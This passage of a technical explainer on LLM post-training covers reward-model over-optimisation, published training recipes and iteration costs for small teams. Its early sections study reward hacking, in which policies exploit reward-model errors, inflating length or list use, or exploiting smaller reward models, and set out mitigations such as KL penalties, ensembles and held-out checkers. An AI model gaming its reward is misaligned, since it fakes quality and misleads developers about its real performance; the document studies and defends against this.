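They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a plain $\log M$ fit about as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. In these tests, they used best-of-N and reweighted existing samples, but didn't train a policy.

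DPO over-optimises too, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also describes how the GPT-4-judged win rates of DPO-type methods change with KL divergence. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't remove the decline in win rate.

All these experiments assume the judge is correct. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because real labels can also differ from what people want. A more accurate reward model would only reproduce such labels more faithfully, which is partly why OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update was a different kind of failure.

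### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the reward model can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, a response that scores 2 points above average has an expected true reward only 1 point above average. Half the apparent gain is noise, but higher-scoring responses are still better on average.

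Quality falls only if high scores come with something harmful. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model learns to favour length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, and the extra length makes them worse. Gao and colleagues link β mainly to this effect, and they link random error to the gap between the proxy's slope and α, which are 1.2 and 1 in the example above.

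### Why best-of-N fails more gently

Best-of-N selects from responses sampled from the original model, so it can't make any response more than N times as likely as before, and each doubling of N adds less than 0.7 nats of KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A long training run can therefore go well past the peak, while a best-of-N system has to generate and score every extra sample. With the coefficients above, best-of-N would need about 24 million samples before gold reward fell back to zero.

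Per nat of KL divergence, best-of-N both improves and over-optimises faster than reinforcement learning, so it isn't safer at the same divergence. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy reward, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold reward. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised.

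Rejection-sampling fine-tuning loses some of the protection if developers repeat it with the same reward model. Under the idealised result of Sessa and colleagues, three rounds of best-of-16 are equivalent to one round of best-of-4,096, well past the peak in the table.

### Best-of-N with thousands of samples

Even without training, best-of-N fails if N is large enough. Suppose the original model writes a certain kind of bad answer once in 10,000 responses, and the reward model mistakenly gives it the top score. The chance that such an answer is selected is 0.16% with 16 samples and 56% with 8,192. The mistake hardly affects the reward model's average accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss it.

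Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the possible loss from over-optimisation grows as $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, where N is the number of responses sampled per prompt and $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's average squared error on the original model's responses. The loss from having too few good candidates shrinks as N grows. The best N balances these two losses, but it depends on the prompt and on $\varepsilon^2$, which developers usually can't measure.

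They also tested best-of-8,192 on GSM8K with the small model Phi-3-Mini. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a single response. The last column shows inference-time pessimism, their alternative to best-of-N.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
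| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Best-of-N did harm only with the weakest reward model. The pessimistic method replaces the KL penalty with one based on the squared ratio between the new and original probabilities, which limits how much more likely any rare response can become. The strength of this penalty is separate from N, so drawing more samples doesn't necessarily mean optimising harder. The pessimistic method prevented the damage from the weakest reward model but made no clear difference with the two strongest. The team tuned the penalty for each case but kept N fixed for best-of-N.

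Huang and colleagues measure expected true reward. Sriraman and Block's *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) instead uses the win rate, which is closer to how developers train and test reward models. Best-of-N can still over-optimise by this measure, but Sriraman and Block prove that a simple variant doesn't.

### When a KL penalty gives no protection

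A KL penalty relies on a policy being unable to collect much false reward while staying close to the reference model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can do this if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose the reference model produces responses with a reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and these high rewards are errors. A new policy matches the reference model except that it produces such responses with probability $10/t$. This raises the average reward by at least 10 for any large $t$. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is about $10/t$ times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of those responses increased. The table compares this with a light-tailed case, where the reference model exceeds $t$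 with probability $e^{-t}$.

| Reward threshold t | Share of responses above it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy gets the same false reward with almost no KL divergence by making its bad responses rarer and more extreme. Nearly all its responses are unchanged, so they are no better than before. Replacing 10 with a larger number would raise the average reward further, and the KL divergence would still shrink towards zero as $t$ grows. No choice of β in the KL penalty prevents this. With light tails, the extreme responses are so improbable to begin with that the KL divergence never drops much below 10 nats.

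Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit if true quality has no upper bound and errors are light-tailed and independent of it. In their tests of real reward models, scores from the 7-billion-parameter Starling model on 16,000 Llama 2 responses looked light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring text also found nothing worth exploiting. Producing its best result 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

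Heavy tails therefore probably did not cause the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails instead, because the features that earn undeserved reward, such as excessive length, also make a response worse. Their theorem is more a warning about other sources of reward. Developers can avoid the problem by capping the reward, but for a goal like trading profit, where rare large gains and losses matter, a cap would distort the goal. They could also change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that penalties based on Rényi divergence, a relative of KL that can give more weight to large probability ratios, prevent unlimited false reward for a broad class of heavy tails.

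### KL penalties and early stopping

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold reward at the same KL divergence, but those trained with it settled at a lower divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model design with open models and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. When they used a single reward model and relied on the penalty alone to avoid over-optimisation, PPO needed a penalty weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold reward.

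Early stopping uses fewer resources, but it requires a measure of quality other than the reward being optimised. A team can save checkpoints at increasing KL divergences, have people compare the checkpoints' responses, and stop where the preference levels off. The KL divergence at the peak is a reasonable first guess for the next run with the same method and a similar reward model.

### Ensembles

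An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. Coste and colleagues trained five on identical data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose five reward models score one response 2.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and all five score another response 0.6. The first response has the higher mean, 0.7 to 0.6, because of a single high score. The second ranks higher if responses are compared by their lowest score, 0.6 to 0.3, or by the mean minus half the variance, 0.60 to 0.49.

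In best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles improved the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Neither of the two cautious rules led to over-optimisation, but using the mean still did when labels were noisy. In PPO, the cautious rules also needed a KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation, but a weight of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably reduce performance.

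Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results at Google with human preference data. They pretrained five copies of the same language model from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, they gave the highest score to different responses more than half the time.

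On a summarisation task, ensembles of reward models worked better when their members differed in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. Best-of-N with a single reward model beat the SFT model's summaries 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning reached 87.3%, and one whose members also differed in pretraining reached 90%. Few teams can afford to pretrain five models for a gain of under five points. Ensembles that differ only in fine-tuning can be much cheaper, and *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one backbone with three scoring heads did about as well as three complete reward models.

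No ensemble corrected the errors that its members shared. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with 8% of the preferred responses and 8% of the rejected ones in the training data. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. The reward models all extrapolated in the same direction far from their training data, so there was no disagreement to penalise. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding models to an ensemble averages out their independent errors, but the policy still optimises any bias they share.

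### Fresh preference data

New comparisons can correct shared errors because they include examples of the policy's new behaviour. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that covering the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold reward by $\beta d \log k$, assuming $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before.

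*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured over-optimisation across four rounds of RLHF, using a policy with 410 million parameters and a gold model with 7 billion. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed above zero even at high divergences for policies that restarted from the SFT model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

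Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the latest batch or a sample of fixed size. Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was the most reliable choice. When training instead continued from the previous policy, the policy often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, and average gold reward didn't get above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Better feedback doesn't necessarily repair an over-optimised policy, which is a reason to keep the SFT checkpoint. These models were very small, however, and larger reward models narrowed the differences between some of the options.

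### A separate reward model for checking

Developers can also keep one reward model out of training to measure progress. Anthropic did this in its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant. It split its preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then optimised the policy against one model and scored it with the other. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. A widening gap is a useful warning of over-optimisation, and checking for it requires no new human labels.

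The check can miss over-optimisation if the two models are too alike. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models overrated outputs chosen by another reward model with the same pretraining, even when the two had been fine-tuned differently. Anthropic's two reward models had seen the same pretraining data, so the gap between their scores may have understated the problem. Different pretraining wasn't enough either. Eisenstein and colleagues saw less over-optimisation when they checked their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data than when they used PaLM 2, a general-purpose model that had not seen those data. A checker should therefore come from a different model family and learn from different comparisons. If a team repeatedly picks the checkpoint with the checker's highest score, it starts to optimise against the checker too, so it still needs some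 human comparisons.

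## How do published recipes combine the methods?

Almost every published recipe starts with SFT and then trains the model on judgements of its responses. In 2023, Meta used rejection sampling for most of this second stage. In 2026 recipes, developers use rejection sampling mainly to prepare data for SFT, then apply reinforcement learning, often to several specialist models that they later merge.

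### Llama 2: rejection sampling, then PPO

OpenAI made InstructGPT in essentially one pass of SFT, reward modelling and PPO. For Llama 2, Meta repeated the cycle and produced five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Meta began with SFT on 27,540 examples. Samples from the resulting model were often as good as the annotators' writing, so Meta put more of its annotation effort into comparisons.

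In each round, Meta used rejection sampling, fine-tuning on the latest model's best response to each prompt. Up to V4, this was the only method. After that, Meta also ran PPO on the fine-tuned model before sampling again. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples. The smaller models trained on its responses, a form of *distillation*, in which one model learns to imitate another.

Through V3, Meta trained each version only on samples from the one before. As a side effect, V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier rounds. *Llama 2* reports that this fixed the problem but gives no figures.

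PPO needs a single reward, but Meta had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as risky or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. A response below this threshold was therefore penalised however helpful it was. On Meta's test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses.

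With GPT-4 as judge, the final model beat ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. Human raters, using a different set of prompts, preferred the 70-billion-parameter model in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% ties, so the result was close to parity.

### Llama 3: six rounds without online reinforcement learning

For Llama 3, Meta dropped PPO and went through the following steps six times:

1. Collect new human comparisons, using the latest models.
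2. Train a reward model on all the comparisons gathered so far.
3. Sample 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round, and keep the one the reward model scores highest.
4. Run SFT on these responses, together with synthetic data and a little human-written data.
5. Run DPO on the newest comparisons.

Meta also averaged the weights of models from runs with different data or settings. It used the reward model mainly to filter data, not to train a policy directly on its scores. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta also tried PPO, but DPO needed less compute on large models and gave better results, especially at following instructions. Using only the newest comparisons kept the DPO pairs close to the current policy's outputs.

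Meta changed DPO in two ways to make training more stable. It added the SFT loss on the chosen response, with a weight of 0.2, to keep that response from becoming less likely. It also masked formatting tokens, such as end markers, because the model had begun to repeat itself or stop abruptly. Both responses in a pair contain these tokens, so DPO pushes their probability up and down at once.

Filtering was harder for code. The largest Llama 3 model (405 billion parameters) gained nothing from training on its own unchecked solutions and sometimes got worse. Meta then ran the solutions through a parser and unit tests, let the model correct its failures, and kept about a million dialogues that passed. For other coding data, Meta tried keeping only responses that an earlier version of Llama 3 gave full marks for correctness and style. Benchmark scores fell because this filter removed mostly hard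 prompts. Meta recovered the loss by revising answers to the hardest prompts until they passed.

### Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: a verifier at the end

Ai2's Tülu 3, from late 2024, has three stages. Lambert, who led the project, says that SFT used about a million examples, DPO about a million preference pairs, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verifier supplies the score, about 10,000 prompts. SFT teaches general instruction following and prepares the model for mathematics and code. DPO mostly makes the model better at conversation. The short RLVR stage improves skills such as mathematics while preserving the model's other abilities.

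Ai2 kept this order for the reasoning and chat versions of Olmo 3 a year later. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, describe a problem that doesn't show up in studies of a single method. One SFT checkpoint scored lower than another before DPO but far higher after it. A team that keeps the best-scoring model at every stage can therefore end up with a worse final model.

### DeepSeek-R1: rejection sampling between two rounds of reinforcement learning

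In January 2025, DeepSeek built its recipe around reinforcement learning. It first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning and no SFT. It then filtered R1-Zero's reasoning and used it as the SFT data for R1. After that, DeepSeek trained R1 on problems with checkable answers until its scores levelled off.

DeepSeek next used rejection sampling, drawing samples from the trained model and filtering them into an SFT dataset of about 800,000 examples. Roughly three quarters were reasoning problems, and the rest were general requests. Fine-tuning on this dataset turned a model specialized in reasoning into a general-purpose assistant. DeepSeek then ran a second round of reinforcement learning, using verifiers for reasoning and reward models for general preferences.

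*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (Tencent, 2026) also places rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning, in this case for a model that controls robots. However, it uses the filtered responses to train a fresh copy of the pretrained model, which learns the reasoning without acquiring any other changes that the first stage made to the weights.

### The 2026 pattern: separate specialists, merged by distillation

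Lambert and Timbers (2026) report in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that training one model on mathematics, code and agent tasks together eventually improves some skills but weakens others. Training a separate specialist model for each skill avoids this conflict and lets different teams work at the same time, but the developers then have to combine the models.

Xiaomi was the first to document the method that many laboratories have since adopted, in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). It is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). Xiaomi starts with SFT, then trains a specialist for each domain, mostly by reinforcement learning. In the last stage, a student model writes a response to each prompt, and the specialist for that domain, its teacher, computes how probable it finds every token the student wrote. The advantage of a token is

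$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the advantage is +0.59, and if the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.61. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, whereas this method gives a token a negative advantage if the teacher assigns it a lower probability than the student did. On average, the updates reduce the student's KL divergence from the teacher. This is the standard KL penalty with the teacher as the reference model. Xiaomi also adds an ordinary reward by default.

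*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared this with other ways of combining skills, all starting from the same SFT version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table uses the paper's benchmark scores to show how much of the specialists' improvement over the SFT model each method kept.

| Method | Mathematics | Following instructions | Fixing software bugs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |
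| Reinforcement learning, one domain after another | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| SFT on the specialists' responses | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| MOPD | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

MOPD has the highest average because it has no weak domain. It leads mixed reinforcement learning by only 1.6 percentage points on software bugs and less than 0.2 points in mathematics. It also reached its final level with far fewer samples per domain, about 25,000 to 30,000 against 150,000 or more, but that count seems to leave out the samples used to train the teachers. SFT on the specialists' responses did worst on software bugs relative to its other scores. Those tasks take many steps, and SFT never trains the student to continue from its own mistakes.

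For V3.2, DeepSeek trained six specialist models, ran SFT on their outputs, and finished with mixed reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces that last stage with distillation from more than ten teachers. DeepSeek compares the teacher's and student's probabilities over the whole vocabulary at each position, because estimates from the sampled token alone were noisy and often made training unstable.

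NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) shows unusually clearly what each stage adds. NVIDIA ran SFT, then RLVR on all domains together, then two rounds of MOPD with more than ten teachers. It trained some of the second round's teachers from the first round's model.

| Benchmark | SFT | RLVR | MOPD, round 1 | MOPD, round 2 | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 63.5 | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
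| Working in a terminal (Terminal Bench 2.0) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Avoiding false answers (OmniScience) | 4.8 | 46.3 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 87.0 |
| Expert exam questions (HLE) | 19.7 | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

Most of the gain from distillation came in the first round. On terminal tasks, the merged model outperformed its specialist teacher, perhaps because it was also trained with the teacher for office tasks. On the exam questions, it closed only 17% of the gap to its teacher. NVIDIA attributes this to the teacher's training on solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which were not in the student's training data. A teacher only scores text that the student generates, so this method can't easily transfer reasoning that the student almost never produces.

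A little SFT on the teacher's data before distillation can help. On GDPval, a test of professional office tasks, the student's score rose from 28.9 to 46.7 with this warm-up and to 35.3 without it. On the exam questions, the warm-up made almost no difference.

### Later releases and exceptions

The pattern spread after June 2026. Moonshot AI trained its January model, Kimi K2.5, with SFT and joint reinforcement learning, and did not mention MOPD. In July, it merged nine specialists into the model's successor, Kimi K3. *Micius-Flash* (2026), an engineering model from November, has four specialists.

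Merging can still go wrong. *Open-MOPD* (2026) found that skills transferred unevenly even when every prompt went to the right teacher, because the loss is summed over tokens, so domains with long responses dominate it. If mathematics answers average 10,000 tokens and chat answers 500, equal numbers of prompts give mathematics 95% of the training signal. *Think Twice* (2026), the report on the Metis-1.6 model, describes more ordinary failures. Its distillation stage made only one update, at a tenth of the intended learning rate, and an automatic clean-up had already deleted the reasoning specialist's best checkpoints.

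Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, from June 2026, has a recipe closer to DeepSeek-R1's. Lambert and Timbers describe three reinforcement learning runs that each train a specialist, then SFT on the specialists' reasoning to combine them, and a final reinforcement learning run. Microsoft AI (2026) adds that the recipe used no distillation from other companies' models.

*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is a partial exception. After SFT, Z.ai trained one model by reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on agent tasks, then on general conversation. Each stage can erode skills learned in the previous ones, so Z.ai ended with on-policy distillation from the model's earlier checkpoints to restore lost skills. *MOPD-Router* (2026) counts GLM-5 among the adopters of MOPD, but GLM-5's teachers are successive stages of one model.

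### Where rejection sampling and reward models remain

Large laboratories still commonly use rejection sampling, mostly to make SFT data. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA used it to collect 3.5 million solutions to programming problems. For GPU programs, NVIDIA generated several candidates, discarded those that failed to compile or gave wrong results, and kept the fastest. For conversation, it used a generative reward model to pick the best of several responses.

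Many of these candidates came from other developers' models, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Z.ai's GLM-5. Filtering them gives NVIDIA good examples, but not the on-policy data that made repeated rejection sampling competitive with GRPO in Xiong and colleagues' experiments. Z.ai also uses rejection sampling for SFT data on logic, code and agent tasks. It masks the mistaken parts of agent runs, much as Slinko and colleagues did.

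Published recipes still use learned reward models mainly where no program can check the answer, and the newer ones are usually generative. NVIDIA found that larger policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in smaller reward models, so it built a judge on Nemotron 3 Ultra itself to train the chat specialist. For GLM-5, Z.ai combines fixed rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models. The generative models are harder to exploit than the outcome models, but their scores are noisier.

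DeepSeek went furthest and dropped scalar reward models for V4. Instead, the policy itself grades responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it both to write and to grade. DeepSeek reports that this needs few human annotations and gives robust scores. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining share errors. The overlap may be even greater when a policy grades its own work.

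Nearly all of this evidence comes from developers that release their models' weights. Lambert writes that leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, but that their developers have not published the full details. Published sources therefore don't show how much OpenAI or Anthropic still rely on rejection sampling, or whether their reward models are scalar or generative.

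## How does iteration speed affect which methods a small team can use?

Post-training takes a lot of trial and error, so a team's progress depends on both how many ideas it can test and how good its methods are. To test an idea, the team prepares data, trains a model, evaluates it and decides whether to keep the change. SFT and DPO mostly lengthen data preparation, while reinforcement learning mostly lengthens training, but evaluation can take longer than either step.

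### Where the time goes

Lambert estimates that developing a recipe takes 10 to 100 times the compute of the final few training runs. For Tülu 3, Ai2 ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations on 7-billion-parameter models, according to *Appendix C. Practical Issues* in Manning's published edition of Lambert's textbook.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that experiments and failed runs for Olmo 3 took 93% of the GPU time Ai2 spent on SFT, 97% for DPO and between 91% and 93% for reinforcement learning. Ai2 therefore spent about 34 GPU-hours on development for each GPU-hour of a final DPO run. For reinforcement learning it spent only 11, probably because each run took so much GPU time that the team could try fewer of them.

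The table compares the final runs for Olmo 3's chat models with those of a much smaller project. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of four adapted two Qwen3 models to reason in Cantonese.

| GPU-hours for the final runs | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7 billion parameters | 167 | 225 | 3,777 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 32 billion | 647 | 775 | 5,706 |
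| CantoneseLLM v2, 8 billion | 47 | 14 | 441 |
| CantoneseLLM v2, 30 billion | 107 | 115 | 1,256 |

Reinforcement learning took 7 to 32 times as much GPU time as DPO, and most of that time went to generating responses. In the longer of Cheng and colleagues' two reinforcement-learning stages, generation took 81% of each step for the smaller model and 87% for the larger one. Morrison and colleagues found that the GPUs updating Olmo 3's weights sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for new responses.

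A faster training method doesn't help much if evaluation is slow. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), a study of information extraction, a training run took about 11 hours with SFT and 33 hours with DPO on one GPU. Evaluating a model on all four of the study's tasks took another 36 to 44 hours. Switching from DPO to SFT would cut training time by two thirds but the combined time for training and evaluation by only about 30%.

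### Memory, settings and debugging

Whether a small team can run a method often depends on memory. In a common setup, training every weight takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimiser state. A model with 8 billion parameters needs 128 GB, not counting the memory for the text it is processing. A frozen model of the same size stores only its weights, which take 16 GB.

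For a model with 8 billion parameters, SFT needs about 128 GB of GPU memory, and DPO needs 144 GB because it also uses a reference model. PPO loads four large models (Hu, 2024). If all four have 8 billion parameters, the policy and critic take 128 GB each and the frozen reference and reward models take 16 GB each, for a total of 288 GB. A standard H100 GPU has 80 GB.

| Method | Large models in memory during training | Generates text during training? | Main difficulty |
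|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | One | No | Getting good responses |
| Reward model for best-of-N | One, often small | No | Getting comparisons; every reply costs more |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | One at a time | In batches, between training runs | Choosing which responses to keep |
| DPO | Two | No, in its standard form | Getting useful pairs |
| GRPO with a verifier | One or two, plus a copy for sampling | At every step | Slow generation and unstable training |
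| PPO | Four | At every step | The same, plus training the critic |

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) rates DPO as similar to SFT in implementation complexity, but Cheng and colleagues ran out of memory running DPO on their larger model with 16 GPUs. It fit on 32, which they got from a shared university cluster on a day when unusually many were available. Because the reference model never changes, a team can reduce memory use by computing its log-probabilities before training.

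Iterative DPO has a similar advantage over PPO because sampling and training happen in separate phases, so the team doesn't need all the models in memory together. Hu reports that iterative DPO typically takes 3 to 10 rounds of 10,000 to 20,000 samples each, whereas PPO updates its sampling policy 50 to 100 times.

Reinforcement learning is also the hardest method to debug. Most of the data don't exist until training is under way, so people can't read them beforehand as they can with SFT. A bad result could come from the reward, the sampling software or the update. Lambert describes modern reinforcement learning as mostly a systems problem in *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook*. Developers have to balance speed against stale samples and small differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them.

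Cheng and colleagues needed four attempts at the longer reinforcement-learning stage for their 30-billion-parameter model:

1. The validation reward reached 0.492, higher than in any later run. Meanwhile, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell by 82%.
2. Correcting for differences between the sampling and training software made the updates stable, but entropy still fell by 54%.
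3. The run ran out of memory after two steps.
4. With a new learning rate and a higher upper clipping limit, the run completed all 300 steps, and entropy rose.

The three failed runs used about 775 GPU-hours, nearly three times the combined total for SFT and DPO on both models. A team that selected runs by reward alone would have kept the first one, even though its policy was collapsing.

DPO's training curves can mislead too. Cheng and colleagues' smaller model learned to tell chosen from rejected responses with 98.5% accuracy after only 14% of its DPO run. But in 88% of the pairs, only one response contained any reasoning, which made the two easy to tell apart. The team judged the result by looking at the model's outputs. Accounts this detailed are unusual because, as Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) notes, published reports generally describe only what worked.

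### Improving replies without retraining the main model

Best-of-N sampling with a reward model avoids most of these difficulties because it doesn't change the main model's weights. The team has to train only the reward model, which can be small. If a new reward model makes replies worse, the team can immediately switch back to the old one. It can also run two reward models with the same main model, so that an A/B test measures only the difference between them. This works even when the main model belongs to another company and the team can't train it.

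The disadvantage is extra computation for every reply. Suppose a conversation has 1,000 tokens so far and the next reply has 60. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists late-2026 prices for Qwen3-8B on Tinker, the company's hosted training service, of $0.195 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million generated. The table uses these prices and assumes that the main model reads the conversation once for all 16 candidates, while the reward model costs a tenth as much per token but rereads the conversation for each candidate.

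| Cost of 1,000 replies | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the conversation | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Generating the candidates | $0.04 | $0.58 |
| Scoring them | – | $0.33 |
| Total | $0.23 | $1.10 |

Best-of-16 takes about five times as much compute as a single response here, rather than 16 times, because most of the compute for a single short reply goes to processing the conversation, which only has to be done once for all 16 responses. For long answers to short questions, the ratio would be closer to 16.

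These costs add up on a busy service. If $1,000 of rejection-sampling fine-tuning could make a single response as good as the best of N, it would pay for itself after about 1.1 million replies. Best-of-N is still a quick way to test whether a reward model is worth training on, and the responses it selects can then be used as fine-tuning data.

Best-of-N also makes users wait. The system can generate the candidates in parallel, but it can't show any text until the last one is finished and the reward model has scored them all. Most chatbots instead stream their replies, showing each word as the model generates it.

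### Chai Research's three-hour test

Chai Research makes an app for chatting with AI characters. Its founder, William Beauchamp, described the company's methods in January 2025 in the Latent Space podcast interview *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*. At the time, Chai had 1.4 million daily users and about five AI researchers.

Chai generates 16 candidates for each reply and uses a reward model to choose one. Beauchamp said a simple version of this model can learn from 50 million past messages to predict whether the user will write back. The app's logs already record whether users wrote back, so nobody has to collect comparisons.

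Chai doesn't stream replies. Beauchamp explained that a complete reply has to be ready in about four seconds, whereas a streamed one can take ten because the user starts reading sooner. A competitor that streams can therefore use a larger, slower model. In effect, Chai gives up some model size so that it can choose from 16 replies.

Chai also combines models without training. It sends half of all requests, chosen at random, to a model that users find smart and the other half to one they find funny. Beauchamp said that predicting the best model for each request was expensive and added little benefit.

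Before it built its rating system, Chai tested models by user retention. It gave different models to different groups of users and waited 30 days to see what share of each group was still active. In the new system, Chai puts a model on a GPU and sends it some of the app's traffic. Users see replies from two models and choose the better one. After about 5,000 completions, which takes around three hours, Chai can rank the model against the others.

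Beauchamp said his team went from testing about three models a week to at least 100. Outside developers can submit models too, so Chai's researchers don't have to train every model themselves.

A 90-day quarter has room for three 30-day tests in a row, or 720 three-hour tests. Including training time makes the difference smaller. In *Adaptive Time Series Reasoning via Segment Selection* (2026), SFT with a small adapter took 40 to 90 minutes, while reinforcement learning on the full 4-billion-parameter model took 23 to 27 hours on four GPUs. The table assumes one hour for SFT and 24 hours for reinforcement learning, and it excludes data preparation.

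| Training time | Loops per quarter, 30-day test | Loops per quarter, 3-hour test |
|---|---|---|
| None (for example, a new prompt) | 3.0 | 720 |
| 1 hour | 3.0 | 540 |
| 24 hours | 2.9 | 80 |

Methods such as DPO and best-of-N have a large speed advantage only when evaluation is fast. Choosing the slower training method cuts the number of loops a team can complete by 85% when each test takes three hours, but barely changes it when each test takes 30 days.

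These figures assume that people work around the clock. A team that completes two tests on each of 64 working days gets through 128 in a quarter. It could also test more than three models with the slow method by running many 30-day tests in parallel. But it would have to wait a month for results before building on them, so it would get only three rounds of improvement per quarter.

Beauchamp credits the faster loop with large improvements in late 2024, when, he said, users began to prefer Chai to its larger competitor Character.AI. But he also thinks Chai grew because Character.AI probably cut its advertising after its founders left, and because Chai began spending $20,000 and later $40,000 a day on its own ads. The growth figures don't show how much each cause contributed. Chai has also published a controlled retention experiment, which is better evidence.

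Few small teams could copy the whole system. According to the interviewer, Chai had spent about $10 million on computation in the previous year. Testing 100 models a week with 5,000 votes each also takes half a million votes. A product with 1,000 daily users who each vote once a day would need five days to test one model.
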